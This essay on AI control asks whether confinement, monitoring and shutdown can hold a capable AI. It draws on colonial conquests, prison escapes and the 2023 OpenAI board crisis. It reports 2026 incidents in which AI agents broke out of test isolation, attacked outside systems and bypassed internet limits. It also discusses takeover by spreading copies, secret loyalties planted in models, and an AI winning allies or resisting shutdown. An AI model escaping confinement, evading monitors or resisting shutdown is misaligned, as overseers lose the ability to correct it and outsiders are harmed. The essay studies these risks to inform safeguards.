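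Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he ambushed and captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, in 1532. Atahualpa felt he had little to fear because he had some 40,000 soldiers nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

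The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, set out to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut out other traders. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, by Kokotajlo's account. Afonso took Goa, which Portugal kept until 1961, but he failed to capture Aden in 1513, and without Aden Portugal could not close the Red Sea route. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Afonso had completed the plan by that year.

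Critics object that disease helped the Spaniards. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army. Kokotajlo replied that a small force could succeed without help from disease, as Afonso's did. That is a fair reply, but Afonso's case is the least impressive of the three because he took ports rather than whole empires.

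The objection that Cortés relied on local allies is stronger. When he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and probably more than 50,000 local soldiers, so Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. Many of the local soldiers came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. One large group of Mexicans beat another with Spanish help, and it is misleading to say that a few hundred men beat an empire. But the case is almost as worrying as a precedent, because Cortés arrived with few resources, learned who hated whom and gained an army by persuasion. His side ended up ruling his allies as well as his enemies.

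Support from home also mattered, especially to Afonso, who could call on more ships and men from Portugal. This dependence gave his king some control over him. In 1515 the king replaced him with a rival, and Afonso died that December, soon after hearing the news. Cortés was harder to recall. The governor of Cuba, who had sent him, tried to cancel his command before he sailed, and in 1520 sent Pánfilo de Narváez with several hundred men to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and persuaded most of his men to join the conquest, much as Napoleon won over the troops at Grenoble. People sent to stop a persuasive agent may end up reinforcing it. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico from Cortés within a few years, but by then the Aztec empire had fallen.

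None of these conquerors was confined. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, received Cortés in his capital, and Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro. The cases are evidence of what a small group can do once let in, so they are more useful for judging how much access to give an AI than whether confinement would work.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has used a different imaginary case to argue that being far ahead is not enough to take over. One modern person could not take over a stone-age world. They might know about antibiotics and rifles but could not make them without mines, factories and thousands of specialists, and they would depend on the local people for food. Cortés, by contrast, arrived with hundreds of armed men and ships that could bring more.

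Ngo's point seems right about a single agent without tools. But the modern visitor knows more than anyone else in the camp and is probably no more intelligent. The visitor is also one person, who needs sleep and may die of an infected cut. An AI with access to computers could run many copies of itself, in a world where the factories already exist. The comparison supports giving an AI very little access, but it gives little reassurance about an AI with as much access as companies now give their agents.

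### AI systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested got past the controls meant to isolate them and took over outside systems, including some at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account at a third service.

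Monitoring had partly worked. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that systems from several companies have attacked outsiders, and that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally launched an attack itself while testing a model. In one case, a contractor told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet. One of the models mistook another company for a simulated target and attacked it. This case is evidence of the contractor's carelessness, but it reveals very little about whether good controls would have held. The OpenAI agents had to get past real controls, so their case is much better evidence that AI systems can defeat confinement.

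In the lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano argues that the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. If he is right, the damage stayed small partly because the agents' aims were limited, and a principal who relies on outside control can't count on that.

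In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had defeated its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* says experts had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

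Three conditions limit what this result shows. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, so the test covered only its built-in protections. And a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The Centre added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

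The extra access makes the test a poor guide to attacks from outside, but it may make the test a better guide to the problem of control, since a company's own AI agent also starts inside the company's network, usually with its own login details. The absence of defenders is a stronger objection to the test. An alert security team might have stopped the models, or might have responded as OpenAI's staff did in June.

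The same network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but never stopped its successors. Napoleon's jailers could learn from his conduct in one year what he might do in the next, because he was not becoming much more able. A barrier's success against one AI model is much weaker evidence that it will hold against the next.

### Counting the attempts

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its chance of success in these conditions were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its chance is probably higher than that. But all the runs were against the same network, so they provide hardly any evidence about how often it would succeed against others.

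We can't calculate a rate from the other cases, because people remember them for how they turned out. Kokotajlo chose three conquests that succeeded. Narváez, whose men Cortés had taken over, led about 300 people inland through Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. A list that included every such expedition would make small groups look much less formidable.

For a few prisons, we do know roughly how many people could have tried to escape. Alcatraz, an island prison near San Francisco, held about 1,500 men between 1934 and 1963, and 36 of them tried. Guards caught 23, shot six dead and recovered the bodies of two who drowned. The other five disappeared. So at most 14% of those who tried got away, or about 0.3% of all prisoners, which means the prison was much more secure than those five disappearances alone would suggest.

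We don't know how many comparable tests of AI confinement there have been, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Five known escapes would be a rate of 10% if there had been 50 tests, and 0.005% if there had been 100,000. The count of escapes may also be wrong, because a company might not notice an inconspicuous escape or might not report it. And most of the models that didn't escape may never have tried, in which case they provide little evidence that the barriers work, just as Napoleon's years on St Helena provide little evidence that the British patrols were effective.

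One well-documented escape can still refute a claim that a type of barrier always holds, and the 2026 cases refute it for the kind of isolation OpenAI was using. We can't infer from them how often better barriers would fail. Even knowing the failure rate might not settle whether those barriers are good enough, since that also depends on the harm one escape could cause. A prison that loses 0.3% of its inmates is good if each escapee can rob a bank, but very bad if any of them could take over the country and free the rest.

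## Would those in charge use their controls in time?

An off switch limits an agent only if somebody uses it while it still works. People hesitate because stopping an AI costs something at once, while the danger is usually uncertain. Let *w* be the chance that a warning is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *f* the share of that loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. On average, stopping is worthwhile when

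*wfL* > *C*

If *L* is 1,000, *C* is 10 and stopping would prevent the whole loss, the principal should stop for any warning that is more than 1% likely to be real.

### Reasons to hesitate

Dependence on the agent raises *C*. A hospital that lets an AI schedule its operations can't switch it off for an afternoon without cancelling surgery. If *C* rises to 100, stopping is worthwhile only when a warning is at least 10% likely to be correct. Developers are also starting to depend on AI for protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Switching off every model would then also switch off the ones protecting the company.

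*f* is lower if rivals would carry on. If they would probably cause the same disaster anyway, so that stopping prevents only a fifth of the loss, the 1% threshold rises to 5% and the 10% threshold to 50%. Political leaders have encouraged the fear that rivals will carry on. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

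Doubt about a warning tempts people to investigate before they act, but it can be better to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. Suppose a warning is 5% likely to be real and an hour's investigation would settle the matter. If the agent really is escaping, it has a 30% chance of getting beyond reach in that hour. If an escape would cause a loss of 1,000 and stopping the agent at once would cause a loss of 10, the principal should stop it at once, because waiting would lose about 15 on average.

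OpenAI adopted a rule like this in August 2026. If staff couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the company's limits on internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the monitor's alert, five times as long as the rule allowed.

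An agent may also have allies who want to keep it running. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users liked the model, and some felt they had lost a friend. The model had not organised the protests, and an AI that was trying to survive could do much more to win such support.

### Five days at OpenAI

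Even when those in charge have undisputed legal authority over a person, that person's allies can defeat them, as happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023. OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission, and no shareholder could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a majority could dismiss him.

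On Friday 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave almost no details. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman left the company that evening.

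Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

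By leaving, the staff could take away most of what made the company valuable. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and perhaps a fortune, but Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, so resigning together was fairly safe. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to use its models.

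According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that letting the company collapse would be consistent with its mission. The same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, so the threat was weak and *f* in the formula was close to zero.

OpenAI's board could decide who held the title of chief executive, but its actual power depended on whom 700 people were willing to work for. Stalin could replace his police chiefs because their officers obeyed the new man. But when OpenAI's board named two successors in three days, the staff still wanted Altman.

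The case is weaker evidence about stopping a dangerous AI. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the dispute had not arisen from worries about product safety. It also found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had warned almost nobody beforehand and never gave the staff a convincing reason. A board that could show its engineers an immediate danger would probably keep the support of more of them. It would be in a worse position if the evidence were technical and disputed and the value of everyone's shares depended on the system it wanted to stop.

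### When developers did stop

AI companies have stopped some of their own work since then, despite competition. Nolan (2026) compared the first two cases in the table in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies stopped or delayed work again before the end of the year.

| Company and date of announcement (2026) | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
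| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model might have critical hacking ability |
| Anthropic, around 1 September | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorised actions during a British government test |
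| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, 30 November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment; no incident had prompted it |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved wrong, it stopped related work until it had confirmed a fix and tested its defences further. It also abandoned the training run, although the training was already penalising the behaviour correctly.

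OpenAI later said the pause had come at "a real competitive cost", without giving a figure, and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Its August changes had also been expensive, as it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was too slow. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited its own use of another, and moved technical staff into safety and security. Smaller research projects continued. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports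 that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, so it made these sacrifices eleven days after gaining public shareholders.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Business Standard describes this as a first step towards slowing recursive self-improvement. If a company produced such a model every 120 days, the wait would take up about 12% of the time between models. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would take up 50 to 75%.

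These cases show that stopping is possible despite competition. They are weaker evidence that it would happen in time, since three of the four followed an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, called them a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions. A company can also withdraw a promise to stop, as Anthropic had done by February, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

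Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he would recognise that moment and act on it. The objection is fair, because the evidence would probably arrive as a series of doubtful warnings, each easier to answer with a six-week delay than with a permanent stop.

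### Legal power to order a shutdown

A government could take part of the decision away from the companies. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems or cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to court within 60 days.

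The bill makes hesitation less likely by specifying who may give the order and by having officials consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital with a working backup loses much less when its main system stops, so *C* is lower.

Under the bill, an incident would include an AI hiding its actions from monitors or interfering with shutdown, so officials wouldn't have to wait for deaths before acting. But the emergency power begins only once the Secretary decides that an incident has occurred, and the bill's definitions leave gaps. Events during structured testing don't count as incidents, even though the Hugging Face breach began in a test. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, that may leave out models that a company uses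 only internally, and according to Axios, an internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is far more than the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million), but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that takes in $50 billion a year (about $137 million). For the largest developers, the main pressure to obey would have to come from the threat of a court order or damage to their reputation.

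Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, sees signs that a large majority in Congress might support kill switches. After the November elections, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Passing a bill over a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects it would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach to win a veto-proof majority for stronger rules or to change Trump's mind, so he wants people to draft good laws beforehand.

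### After a system leaves its developer's machines

A developer can stop a system on its own computers by ending the processes that run it. Once copies run elsewhere, somebody has to find them, persuade or force the owners of the machines to act, and keep the copies from coming back. Some owners may be in hostile countries, and others may not know they are hosting copies. Christiano discussed the difficulty of shutdown in his second Hinton Lecture. According to Christiano and Wiblin, he thinks an out-of-control swarm of models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could succeed. He advises slowing down now, while people build the security and institutions they would need to slow down more later.

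The speed of the response matters because the copies can multiply. Suppose 1,000 copies double in number every day, and responders then remove a fixed share. If they remove 75%, the number halves each day, and about one copy is left after ten days. If they remove 40%, the number grows by a fifth each day and passes 6,000 in ten days. Real copies couldn't double for long, because the most capable models need specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres that people can find. A smaller or less capable copy could run in many more places.

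Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, considered three measures the United States could take alone, at short notice, against an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened humanity (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

| Measure | Intended effect | Side effects | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage the computers and power grids the AI uses | Loss of electricity and communications for people; other nuclear powers might think they were under attack | Buildings shield computers, and nobody can know the effect without trying it |
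| Shutting down the internet | Copies can't spread or coordinate | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and armed forces | The internet has too many separate routes, and the AI might find others |
| Releasing specialised AI | It competes with the rogue AI for computers, or hunts and deletes it | The new AI might also escape control | It may need as much independence as the AI it is fighting |

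Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Vermeer estimated that it would take about 150 explosions for the pulses to cover a tenth of the world's land strongly enough. He found the specialised AI more promising but highly speculative. One advantage is that it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power.

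Vermeer concluded that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. This conclusion applies to the last stage of a disaster. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would probably work better while the copies were still in a few known places.

Governments might not act at that stage, because they might not know what they were facing. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues found in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The organisers did not tell them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week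 later. Many then thought an effective response might be almost impossible, because the agents had spread so far.

One answer is to build the means of stopping before anyone needs them. *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a research institute that favours a long halt to frontier AI development, describes an international "off switch", an agreed ability to monitor and restrict AI at some later date. This would save governments the time they otherwise spend working out whom to call and what they are allowed to do, but it would also give a few people extraordinary power.

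### Who holds the switch

People who control a very capable AI could use it against everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Today, anyone trying to seize a country needs help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership declared they had taken power, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader might need hardly anyone's consent.

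Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people in the armed forces and government with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might then build into their successors, so that a country's army and civil service came to rely on systems that would act on one person's signal. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design new weapons. The third route needs no hidden flaw, because the AI only has to do what the people controlling it ask.

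The safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose are mostly checks on those in charge. They say developers should write rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, and have independent groups test whether models follow them. Developers should also search models for secret loyalties and prevent staff from tampering with them. They should tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, and share advanced capabilities with several independent bodies. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues would avoid putting all frontier development in one national project unless other dangers made it necessary.

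That last piece of advice conflicts with the need to stop quickly. A single project has no domestic rivals, so its leaders would lose less by pausing it, but whoever ran it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Competition between several developers makes a coup harder, but it also means each developer loses more by pausing. OpenAI also says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and its proposed limits are meant to keep careful companies from falling behind.

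Several people can also share control of a switch. Suppose five people vote on whether to shut a system down. Each has an independent 80% chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop, and a 2% chance each year of wanting to abuse the power.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of abuse in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.008% |
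| All five | 33% | Almost zero |

Three votes out of five look best here, but much less so if all five voters owe their jobs to the same president. The right number also depends on what is being decided. Shutting a system down by mistake is usually easier to fix than letting somebody use it to take over a country, so a shutdown should need fewer votes than giving an AI command of weapons. But an official could also abuse the power to shut systems down, for example by switching off an AI that journalists or an opposition party relied on in the last week of an election. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* the company could appeal, but its system would probably stay off until after the election.

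The proposal that AI should refuse to help with a coup relies least on outside control, because it depends on what the AI wants. An AI that is allowed to disobey unlawful orders might also resist a lawful shutdown that it mistakes for an unlawful one. Developers could reduce this danger by training the AI to refuse to take part but never to resist being switched off. But if the people who control the AI attempt the coup, the AI itself has to refuse, because those who would normally enforce the refusal are giving the order.
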